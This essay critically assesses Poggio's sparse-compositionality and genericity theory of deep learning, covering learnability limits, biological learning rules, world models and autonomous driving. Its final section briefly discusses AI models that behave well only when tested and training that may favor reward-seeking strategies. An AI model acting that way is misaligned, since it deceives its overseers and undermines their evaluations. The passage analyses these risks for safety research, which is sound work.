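Even if a network can represent a function, training may not find the right weights, and a network that fits the examples may not generalize. The 700-parameter network also has to have the right wiring. There are 315 ways to arrange eight inputs in a balanced binary tree, and more than 638 million ways to arrange sixteen.

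In *A Perspective*, Poggio claims that gradient descent avoids the curse of dimensionality because the number of parameters isn't exponential. This doesn't follow, since the right values can be hard to find even when there are few parameters. A combination lock with only ten dials, for example, has so many possible combinations that it is hard to open.

A 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali makes the problem precise. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptography relies on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. With such functions, one can build small circuits that contain a secret key and whose outputs look random to anyone without it. No efficient method can learn these circuits from examples, because a method that predicted new outputs would break the cryptography. Yet all these circuits are compositionally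 sparse. Danhofer and colleagues accept this, and say that compositional sparsity is necessary for representing a function efficiently but not sufficient for learning it.

Gradient descent also fails on functions with no secret code in them. The standard example is parity, which outputs whether the number of 1s among a chosen subset of the inputs is even. A tree of two-input gates computes this easily. But *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that for networks big enough to represent parity, there is always some target that gradient descent can't learn in polynomially many steps. The proof covers gradient descent on the whole training set at once, not stochastic gradient descent, and most targets might still be easy. Yet a computer can learn parity quickly with ordinary algebra, because each example gives one linear equation about which inputs matter.

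### Showing the working

Poggio answers that training can use the intermediate steps. If a learner has examples of the inputs and outputs of each small function, it can learn each one separately and then combine them.

Parity illustrates this. If each example gives the running tally after every input as well as the final answer, the learner can see whether a 1 in a given position flips the tally. A few examples are then enough to find out which positions count.

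Poggio thinks this is one reason transformers work. They learn to predict every word of a text instead of only the last, so they train on many of the intermediate steps that people write down. Eran Malach proved in 2023 that for any efficiently computable function there is a data set from which even a very simple next-word predictor can learn it. In his paper with GPT-5, Poggio recast this result in terms of the graph, with one training item for each gate.

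Poggio's answer assumes that "there is a data set" containing every intermediate step, but to write those steps down, somebody must already have a program that computes the function. For one of the cryptographic circuits, the steps would reveal the key. His answer explains how learning can be easy once the steps are available, but not how a learner gets them. It is fairly convincing for arithmetic or computer code, where people often show their working, but less so for image recognition, where networks learned from pictures and labels alone.

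Danhofer and colleagues say it is an open question how much of this help a learner needs. They cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent can work out which inputs matter, but it is unknown whether it can find the small functions deeper in the graph. Little seems to have changed since then, as *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (October 2026) still describes learnability and optimization as questions that Poggio's papers leave open.

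### Genericity

Poggio proposes that genericity explains how gradient descent can succeed without being given the steps. Poggio and Gabrieli define a generic function as one that keeps its general character when the origin of its input variables is shifted.

To see why a shift could matter, take a target that depends on only one hidden direction $w$ among $d$ inputs, so that $y = g(w \cdot x)$. Gradient descent has to find $w$. One can write $g$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. The degree of the first one that appears, leaving out the constant, is the information exponent of $g$. According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), the time simple gradient methods need to get a first hold on $w$ grows roughly like

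$$d^{\,\text{IE}-1}$$

With a thousand inputs, that means about a thousand for an exponent of 2 and a million for an exponent of 3.

The function $g(z) = z^3 - 3z$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree 3, so its exponent is 3. Shifting $z$ by a small amount $a$ adds a linear term, $3a^2 z$, to the Hermite expansion and lowers the exponent to 1. The function was hard to learn only because the origin was in exactly the right place. Poggio thinks nature has no preferred origin, so functions worth learning shouldn't depend on such a coincidence.

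This is an attractive idea, but a linear term also has to be large enough to use. If the inputs are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the parity of 20 inputs is their product. Shifting every input by 0.1 gives each linear term a coefficient of $0.1^{19}$, or $10^{-19}$, which is too small to guide gradient descent. Poggio and Gabrieli do ask for "sufficiently strong" low-order terms, but shifting the origin doesn't guarantee that strength, so it has to be assumed separately.

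Where there is a usable signal, it can lead a learner to the harder parts of a function. Unlike $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ includes simpler terms that can guide gradient descent. It can find $x_1$ first, then $x_2$, then $x_3$, each building on what came before. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues call this a staircase, and proved in 2021 that suitable deep networks can learn such functions efficiently.

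Some direct evidence also supports genericity. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) studies targets that depend on a few hidden directions instead of one. It proves that a two-layer network can learn generic targets of this kind from a number of examples proportional to $d$, which is about as few as any method could use. The noise-sensitivity paper likewise describes the hardest targets in one class as "extremely fine-tuned", much as Poggio would expect. But it also identifies a source of difficulty, involving noise, that symmetry alone does not explain. These results concern idealized targets and are far from covering deep networks trained on real data.

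Poggio's accounts of how well established genericity is conflict. In his January 2026 post, he calls it "more conjectural" than sparse compositionality. In the prologue to the 4 March version of his lecture draft, he says that both principles are "not heuristic conjectures, but logical inevitabilities". The next sentences are more careful and derive genericity from an assumption that the choice of coordinates doesn't matter. The same draft also has a chapter called "More on Genericity Conjecture", with a section on missing ingredients. The post's description is right, because something that follows from an assumption about the world is only as certain as the assumption.

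### A property that everything has

A more basic problem is that sparse compositionality can't explain why networks learn to recognize faces but not to compute cryptographic functions. Both tasks are sparsely compositional, as is everything else that a computer can do in reasonable time.

Poggio can fairly reply that the property still rules out most functions. There are $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits, and almost all of them need circuits of exponential size. Restricting attention to the rest explains how a network of reasonable size could represent the target at all. But to explain why some of those targets are learnable and others aren't, he needs genericity, which is a conjecture. Poggio Lab's post on genericity is subtitled "Why learning works at all—and why not all functions are learnable". Most of the explanation therefore depends on the conjecture, since the theorem covers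 the easier part.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) raise a different objection in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*. They doubt that one can assume in practice that real targets have the property. Their example is a body moving under gravity, whose path depends on every other mass in the universe. They also quote Ohad Shamir's remark that such theories trade the curse of dimensionality for a "curse of sparsity", since it is unsurprising that a network can closely approximate a function with the same structure as its own.

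The gravity example is weaker than it looks. The force on a body is a sum of pulls, each depending on only two bodies, and one can add the pulls two at a time. Ten bodies form 45 pairs. Dominitz and Manski used an earlier definition that required "few" small functions, whereas the 2025 definition allows polynomially many.

The remaining objection is chaos, since three or more bodies can magnify a tiny error enormously over time. Poggio told Brain Inspired that chaotic systems such as the weather are very likely not efficiently computable, because predicting further ahead takes exponentially more precise measurements. He thus accepts that some of nature may fall outside his theorem. This probably concedes too much, because in many chaotic systems the difficulty is getting the data rather than doing the computation. If errors double every day, a forecast 30 days ahead needs measurements about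 a billion times more precise. Nobody can measure the atmosphere that well, but a computer would have to carry only nine more decimal digits.

### Rival principles

Danhofer and colleagues discuss two alternatives to their view. One is the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data occupy only a small, low-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs. All the pictures of a rotating pen, for example, lie along a single curve, however many pixels they have. A network then has to find the curve and learn a function along it. Danhofer and colleagues object that finding the curve may be hard for real data, but they allow that both this idea and their own may be needed.

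Poggio went further on the podcast Brain Inspired and called the manifold hypothesis and sparse compositionality equivalent, while admitting that he hadn't done the mathematics. They don't seem to be equivalent, because the manifold hypothesis is about which inputs occur, whereas sparse compositionality is about how a function of those inputs can be broken into simpler ones. For example, parity can be computed by combining two bits at a time, even when the inputs are all possible strings of bits and so don't lie on any lower-dimensional surface.

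The other alternative is the multi-index model, in which the output depends on a few directions in the input space. The paper's reasonable objection is that most results about this model cover shallow networks trained in unrealistic ways. But much of the evidence for genericity comes from the same model, so the objection also applies to Poggio's own conjecture.

Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022), in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, offer a rival pair of principles for brains and machines. Parsimony says that a learner should find the low-dimensional structure in what it observes and store it compactly. They measure success by

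$$\Delta R = R(Z) - R^c(Z)$$

where $Z$ is the learner's internal representation of the data, $R(Z)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to encode all of it together, and $R^c(Z)$ is the average number needed for each class on its own. A high $\Delta R$ means that cats are close to other cats and far from dogs. Self-consistency says that the learner should be able to regenerate its input from the stored version, well enough that it can't itself tell the copy from the original.

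Ma and colleagues, like Poggio, say that intelligence would be impossible without a particular kind of structure, but theirs is different from his. The main practical difference is that Ma and colleagues specify what a network should optimize. They can derive a network's layers from the measure, with each layer taking a small step toward a higher $\Delta R$. Poggio's theorem guarantees that a suitable graph exists, but a function usually has many such graphs, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a trained network will use. In 2023, Ma's group extended its approach with CRATE, a transformer-like network derived from a version of the measure that also rewards sparse representations. CRATE classified images respectably, though not quite as well as the best conventional transformers.

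## What brains and working AI systems show

Poggio's theorem applies to anything that runs on a computer, but it may not apply to brains. He needs evidence from biology to settle that question, and he acknowledges that he has little.

### Comparing two intelligences

On Brain Inspired, Poggio described language models as the first other intelligences that people have been able to study. He compared this to genetics, where biologists learned a great deal about human genes from the genomes of the fruit fly and the worm *C. elegans*. He thinks comparing human and artificial intelligence could teach us as much.

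Biologists can learn about human genes from fly genes because both come from a common ancestor. When they put a mouse gene for building eyes into a fly, the fly grew extra fly eyes. Brains and language models have no common ancestor. In principle, this could make any similarity between them better evidence, because when two things arrive at the same solution independently, as the eyes of octopuses and people did, that suggests the solution suits the problem. But language models learned from vast amounts of human writing, so a model may reason like a person only because it learned to imitate people.

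Networks that learn from photographs probably provide the best evidence for principles shared by brains and machines. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognizing objects, the better it predicted how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures. The best network accounted for about half of the predictable variation in the responses of a high-level visual area, even though it had not been trained on data from brains. But in 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that this relationship weakened among the most accurate networks. Recognizing objects seems to lead brains and machines to similar solutions, but only up to a point.

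None of this is evidence for sparse compositionality in particular. When the interviewer asked Poggio whether he knew of any evidence across species that brains use it, he said no. He guesses that the cortex, which handles language and mathematics, is probably compositional, and that older structures such as the basal ganglia may be less so.

The claim that brains are sparsely compositional is also hard to test. If a computer can simulate a brain efficiently, the theorem implies that the brain is sparsely compositional, whatever its circuits look like. To be testable, the claim would have to specify which parts a brain reuses, and where.

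Poggio's more concrete candidate for a shared mechanism is associative memory, which retrieves something stored when it receives a related cue. In *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution* (Poggio, 2026), he argues that both kinds of intelligence rest on it. A simple reflex links a flash of light to an escape movement. A transformer compares the current word with earlier ones and retrieves a blend of whatever matches best. The resemblance is real, but retrieval by similarity is a very general operation, which search engines also perform.

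### A network that assembles its own learning machinery

How brains learn is a more promising place to look. Poggio said on Brain Inspired that finding the brain's equivalent of backpropagation could establish a deep connection between neuroscience and machine learning, because biologists could then look for the circuit that implements it.

He long doubted, with good reason, that such a circuit existed. Backpropagation sends errors back through a network using the same weights that carried the signal forward. Nerve fibers normally carry signals one way, so a brain would need a separate set of return connections, each as strong as its forward counterpart, and it is hard to see how their strengths would come to match.

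Poggio and five co-authors now have a possible answer. Their paper, *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin et al., 2024), which *PNAS* published in October 2026, describes a network that builds its own learning circuit from random connections. "The brain has to organize itself," Qianli Liao says in the MIT News article *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026).

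The network has two streams of units. One carries information about an image up to a guess, and the other carries the error back down. Connections run within each stream and between the two in both directions, which makes four sets, and all four start out random. The connections between the streams don't make units fire. They only deliver signals that guide learning. Each set then changes by the same kind of local rule:

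$$\Delta W = \eta\, s_{\text{post}}\, s_{\text{pre}}^{\top} - \gamma W$$

Here $s_{\text{pre}}$ is the activity of the sending units, $s_{\text{post}}$ is the signal reaching the receiving units, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is a slow decay.

Let $V$ be the connections from the upward stream to the downward one, and $\bar V$ the connections coming back. Both grow by the same product of activities. Subtracting one from the other cancels the growth and leaves only the decay, so the mismatch between them after $t$ steps is

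$$E_t = (1-\gamma)^t\,E_0, \qquad E = V - \bar V^{\top}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.01, the mismatch halves about every 69 steps. The two sets end up matching without anyone having wired them to match.

The proof assumes that $V$ and $\bar V$ learn at the same rate. That assumption probably didn't hold in the image experiments, where $\bar V$ needed the highest learning rates, usually four times that of the forward connections. But the two still come to match, up to a constant factor, because dividing each set by its own learning rate makes the growth cancel again.

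Liao and colleagues tested the network on seven sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, the network got 51.9% right, compared with 50.4% for backpropagation and 47.9% for feedback alignment, an older method that sends errors back through fixed random connections. It beat backpropagation on six of the seven sets and lost on the other by 0.05 percentage points. These are good results for a brain-like method, but the experiment matched backpropagation only in a simple kind of network that is now outdated for this task. Convolutional networks passed 90% on CIFAR-10 over a decade ago.

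The network performed well only when all four sets of connections could learn. When only the forward ones could change, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 40%, no better than a linear model. The network also did best when the downward stream had five to eight times as many parameters as the upward one. Feedback is similarly heavy in parts of the brain. The visual cortex sends roughly ten times as many connections back to its relay station in the thalamus as the eye sends there.

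The main gap is that the downward stream must also transform the error much as backpropagation would. Liao and colleagues prove that the network follows a generalized form of gradient descent if this second kind of mismatch stays small, but they don't prove that it stays small. The mismatch mostly shrank in a stable run with three hidden layers, but a run with four went wrong. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary on the paper, Huh (2026) points out that small errors compound as the signal travels back through more layers.

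Huh also notes that no one has yet directly shown that the cortex has connections that teach a neuron without helping to make it fire. The network finishes its guess about a still image before learning from it, whereas a brain has to learn from a continuous stream of input.

The experiment suggests that brains could learn this way, but Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show they do. Biologists could test for this mechanism. If the cortex uses it, all four kinds of connection should exist there and change with learning. Under feedback alignment, only the forward connections should change. Even a positive result would support a shared method of learning more than it would support sparse compositionality or genericity.

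### The same picture from a tangled network

In June 2026, Do, Shah and colleagues found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that a network that learns a function built from simple parts usually doesn't have simple parts itself. They used pictures from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images by choosing their favorites over many generations. The networks bred this way to draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple have clean, reusable parts. Gradient descent can train another network to draw almost the same skull, but each feature is spread across many of its units.

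To measure this, Do and colleagues nudged one weight at a time and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed a skull. A network's score is the fraction of its weights that pass this test. They then removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and retrained what was left, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The smaller networks scored above zero on all three pictures, while networks cut to the same size by three standard methods scored zero on all of them. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and the score dropped quickly with more or fewer.

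The study covered only small, fully connected networks and no transformers. The score is also questionable because it partly measures robustness, since a weight that does nothing would pass the test. But the result is still a problem for Poggio and Gabrieli's claim that sparse compositionality explains how interpretability can arise. The tangled skull network also runs on a computer, so it is sparsely compositional by Poggio's own theorem, which means that sparse compositionality in his sense doesn't make a network readable.

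### What language models lack

Many people think that AI and neuroscience have gone separate ways. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a simple on-off device, and contrasts these networks with the brain's great variety of cells. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo, a neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta, discusses the "divergent paths" of the two fields. The interview suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term.

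This doesn't refute Poggio, who agrees that it makes no sense to think the brain is a transformer. He is looking for principles that brains and transformers could both use in very different forms. But the more abstract a principle is, the fewer differences between the two can count as evidence against it.

Poggio also says in his lectures that language models lack a world model, by which he means a grounding in physical reality like the one that lets a monkey understand gravity without words. He thinks evolution built such models first and added language later, and he once summed this up as "Language is just a subtitle track for a world model." He says language models also lack lasting memory, exploration and the ability to keep learning while in use. One of his headings is "Why LLMs Violate Genericity". This seems to conflict with his use of genericity to explain why gradient descent works,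 since language models are gradient descent's greatest success.

The evidence on world models is mixed. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. So predicting sequences can produce a world model of a sort.

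It doesn't always produce a good one. Another group trained a model on driving routes through Manhattan. It gave directions well until the researchers blocked 1% of the streets, when its performance "cratered", according to Quanta Magazine. The model had a set of conflicting guesses rather than one consistent map. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports a broader test by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in which models that predicted well mostly couldn't apply what they had learned to a slightly different domain. One model predicted planetary orbits accurately but failed to recover Newton's law of gravity when the researchers adapted it to predict forces.

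These were specially trained models, much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, which can carry out long software tasks that require keeping track of what their actions do. Poggio's claim that language models lack a world model is therefore too strong. A more accurate claim would be that their world models can be patchy in ways that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

Engineers are also building world models without waiting for a theory. Fortune (2026) reported in May on this growing effort, much of which goes back to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They proposed that an AI should first learn a simulation of its environment, then practice and plan inside it.

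### From understanding to trust

Poggio and Gabrieli write of "AI we can trust, extend, and reason about" as though trust followed from understanding, but they never explain why it would.

With a good theory, engineers could predict when a system will generalize, and so know where it is safe to use. They could identify tasks on which the system must fail, as cryptographers already do for some functions. They would also know how to interpret the system's parts, so they could inspect what it had learned before relying on it.

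All three would be useful, but Poggio's theory is some way from providing them. His results on generalization apply to new cases that resemble the training data, and the blocked streets in Manhattan didn't resemble it. The hardness results come more from cryptography than from his principles. The tangled skull shows how much work remains on interpreting networks.

### The last 1%

Poggio's best example of the problem of trust is self-driving cars. In the late 1990s he rode through the narrow streets of central Stuttgart in a Mercedes that steered itself while a driver kept their hands close to the wheel. His group's pedestrian detector from the same period made about a thousand errors an hour. Daimler-Benz then held a three-day workshop on autonomous driving, brought in lawyers for the last half-day, and canceled the project.

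Around 2015 Poggio interviewed at Uber and heard people talk about autonomous driving as something to do in the next six months. In January 2026 he said that no car could yet drive everywhere a person can, and that the "last 1%" of reliability might take a long time.

That last part has gone better than his remark suggests, at least in some places. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles this way by September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. But companies still launch driverless taxis one city at a time, and the cars still have trouble with unusual situations. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped in the street.

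Self-driving car companies closed most of the gap through engineering, using deep networks, far more data, laser sensors, detailed maps, simulation and years of driving with a person ready to take over. None of this required knowing why deep networks generalize.

Theory did help in one place. In 2017 Amnon Shashua and two colleagues at Mobileye published formal rules for safe driving. One of them gives the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

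$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it reacts and then brakes at $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$. If both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, the reaction time is half a second, and $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 4 and 8 meters per second squared, the distance is about 40 meters.

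This is school physics. It lets engineers guarantee something about a system that contains a network nobody fully understands, but it doesn't guarantee that the cameras have detected the car in front.

### Trust without a theory

People trust pilots without a theory of the brain. They rely on licenses, track records, a second pilot and crash investigations. The same approach can work for machines if there is enough testing. If a fleet of self-driving cars had a chance $p$ of a fatal crash per mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one would be $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles, so about 240 million miles without a fatal crash would be good evidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. A large fleet can cover that distance in a year or two.

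This works for cars because crashes mostly happen one at a time, the company can fix the cause, and a car drives the same whether or not anyone is counting crashes. A very capable AI system might not meet any of these conditions. A single failure could be too large to recover from, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

Poggio's theory would not help much with a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, because the theory is about what a network can learn, not which goals it has learned. Two models could behave identically throughout training, one because it aims to help its users and the other because it aims for a high score. Both are efficiently computable, and gradient descent might find either. They would behave differently only when helping users and scoring well required different actions. Someone who could examine the models' internal parts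 might tell them apart before then, so a way to do this is probably the most valuable thing a theory of intelligence could offer here.

A different kind of theory might address goals directly by working out which strategies reinforcement learning favors. For a fixed amount of practice, more varied training might favor strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

A rough example shows why this could happen. Suppose a company does a million practice runs. If it uses them all on one task, a trick that works only on that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards each get a million chances to earn a reward. If it spreads the runs evenly over a thousand tasks, each task's trick gets only a thousand chances, while the general habit still gets a million.

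A theory of this kind would be much narrower than the one Poggio wants, and it wouldn't depend on how brains work. But it would be meant to predict which of several learnable strategies a system ends up with, and sparse compositionality can't predict that. If the predictions held for large models, companies could use them to choose their mix of training tasks.
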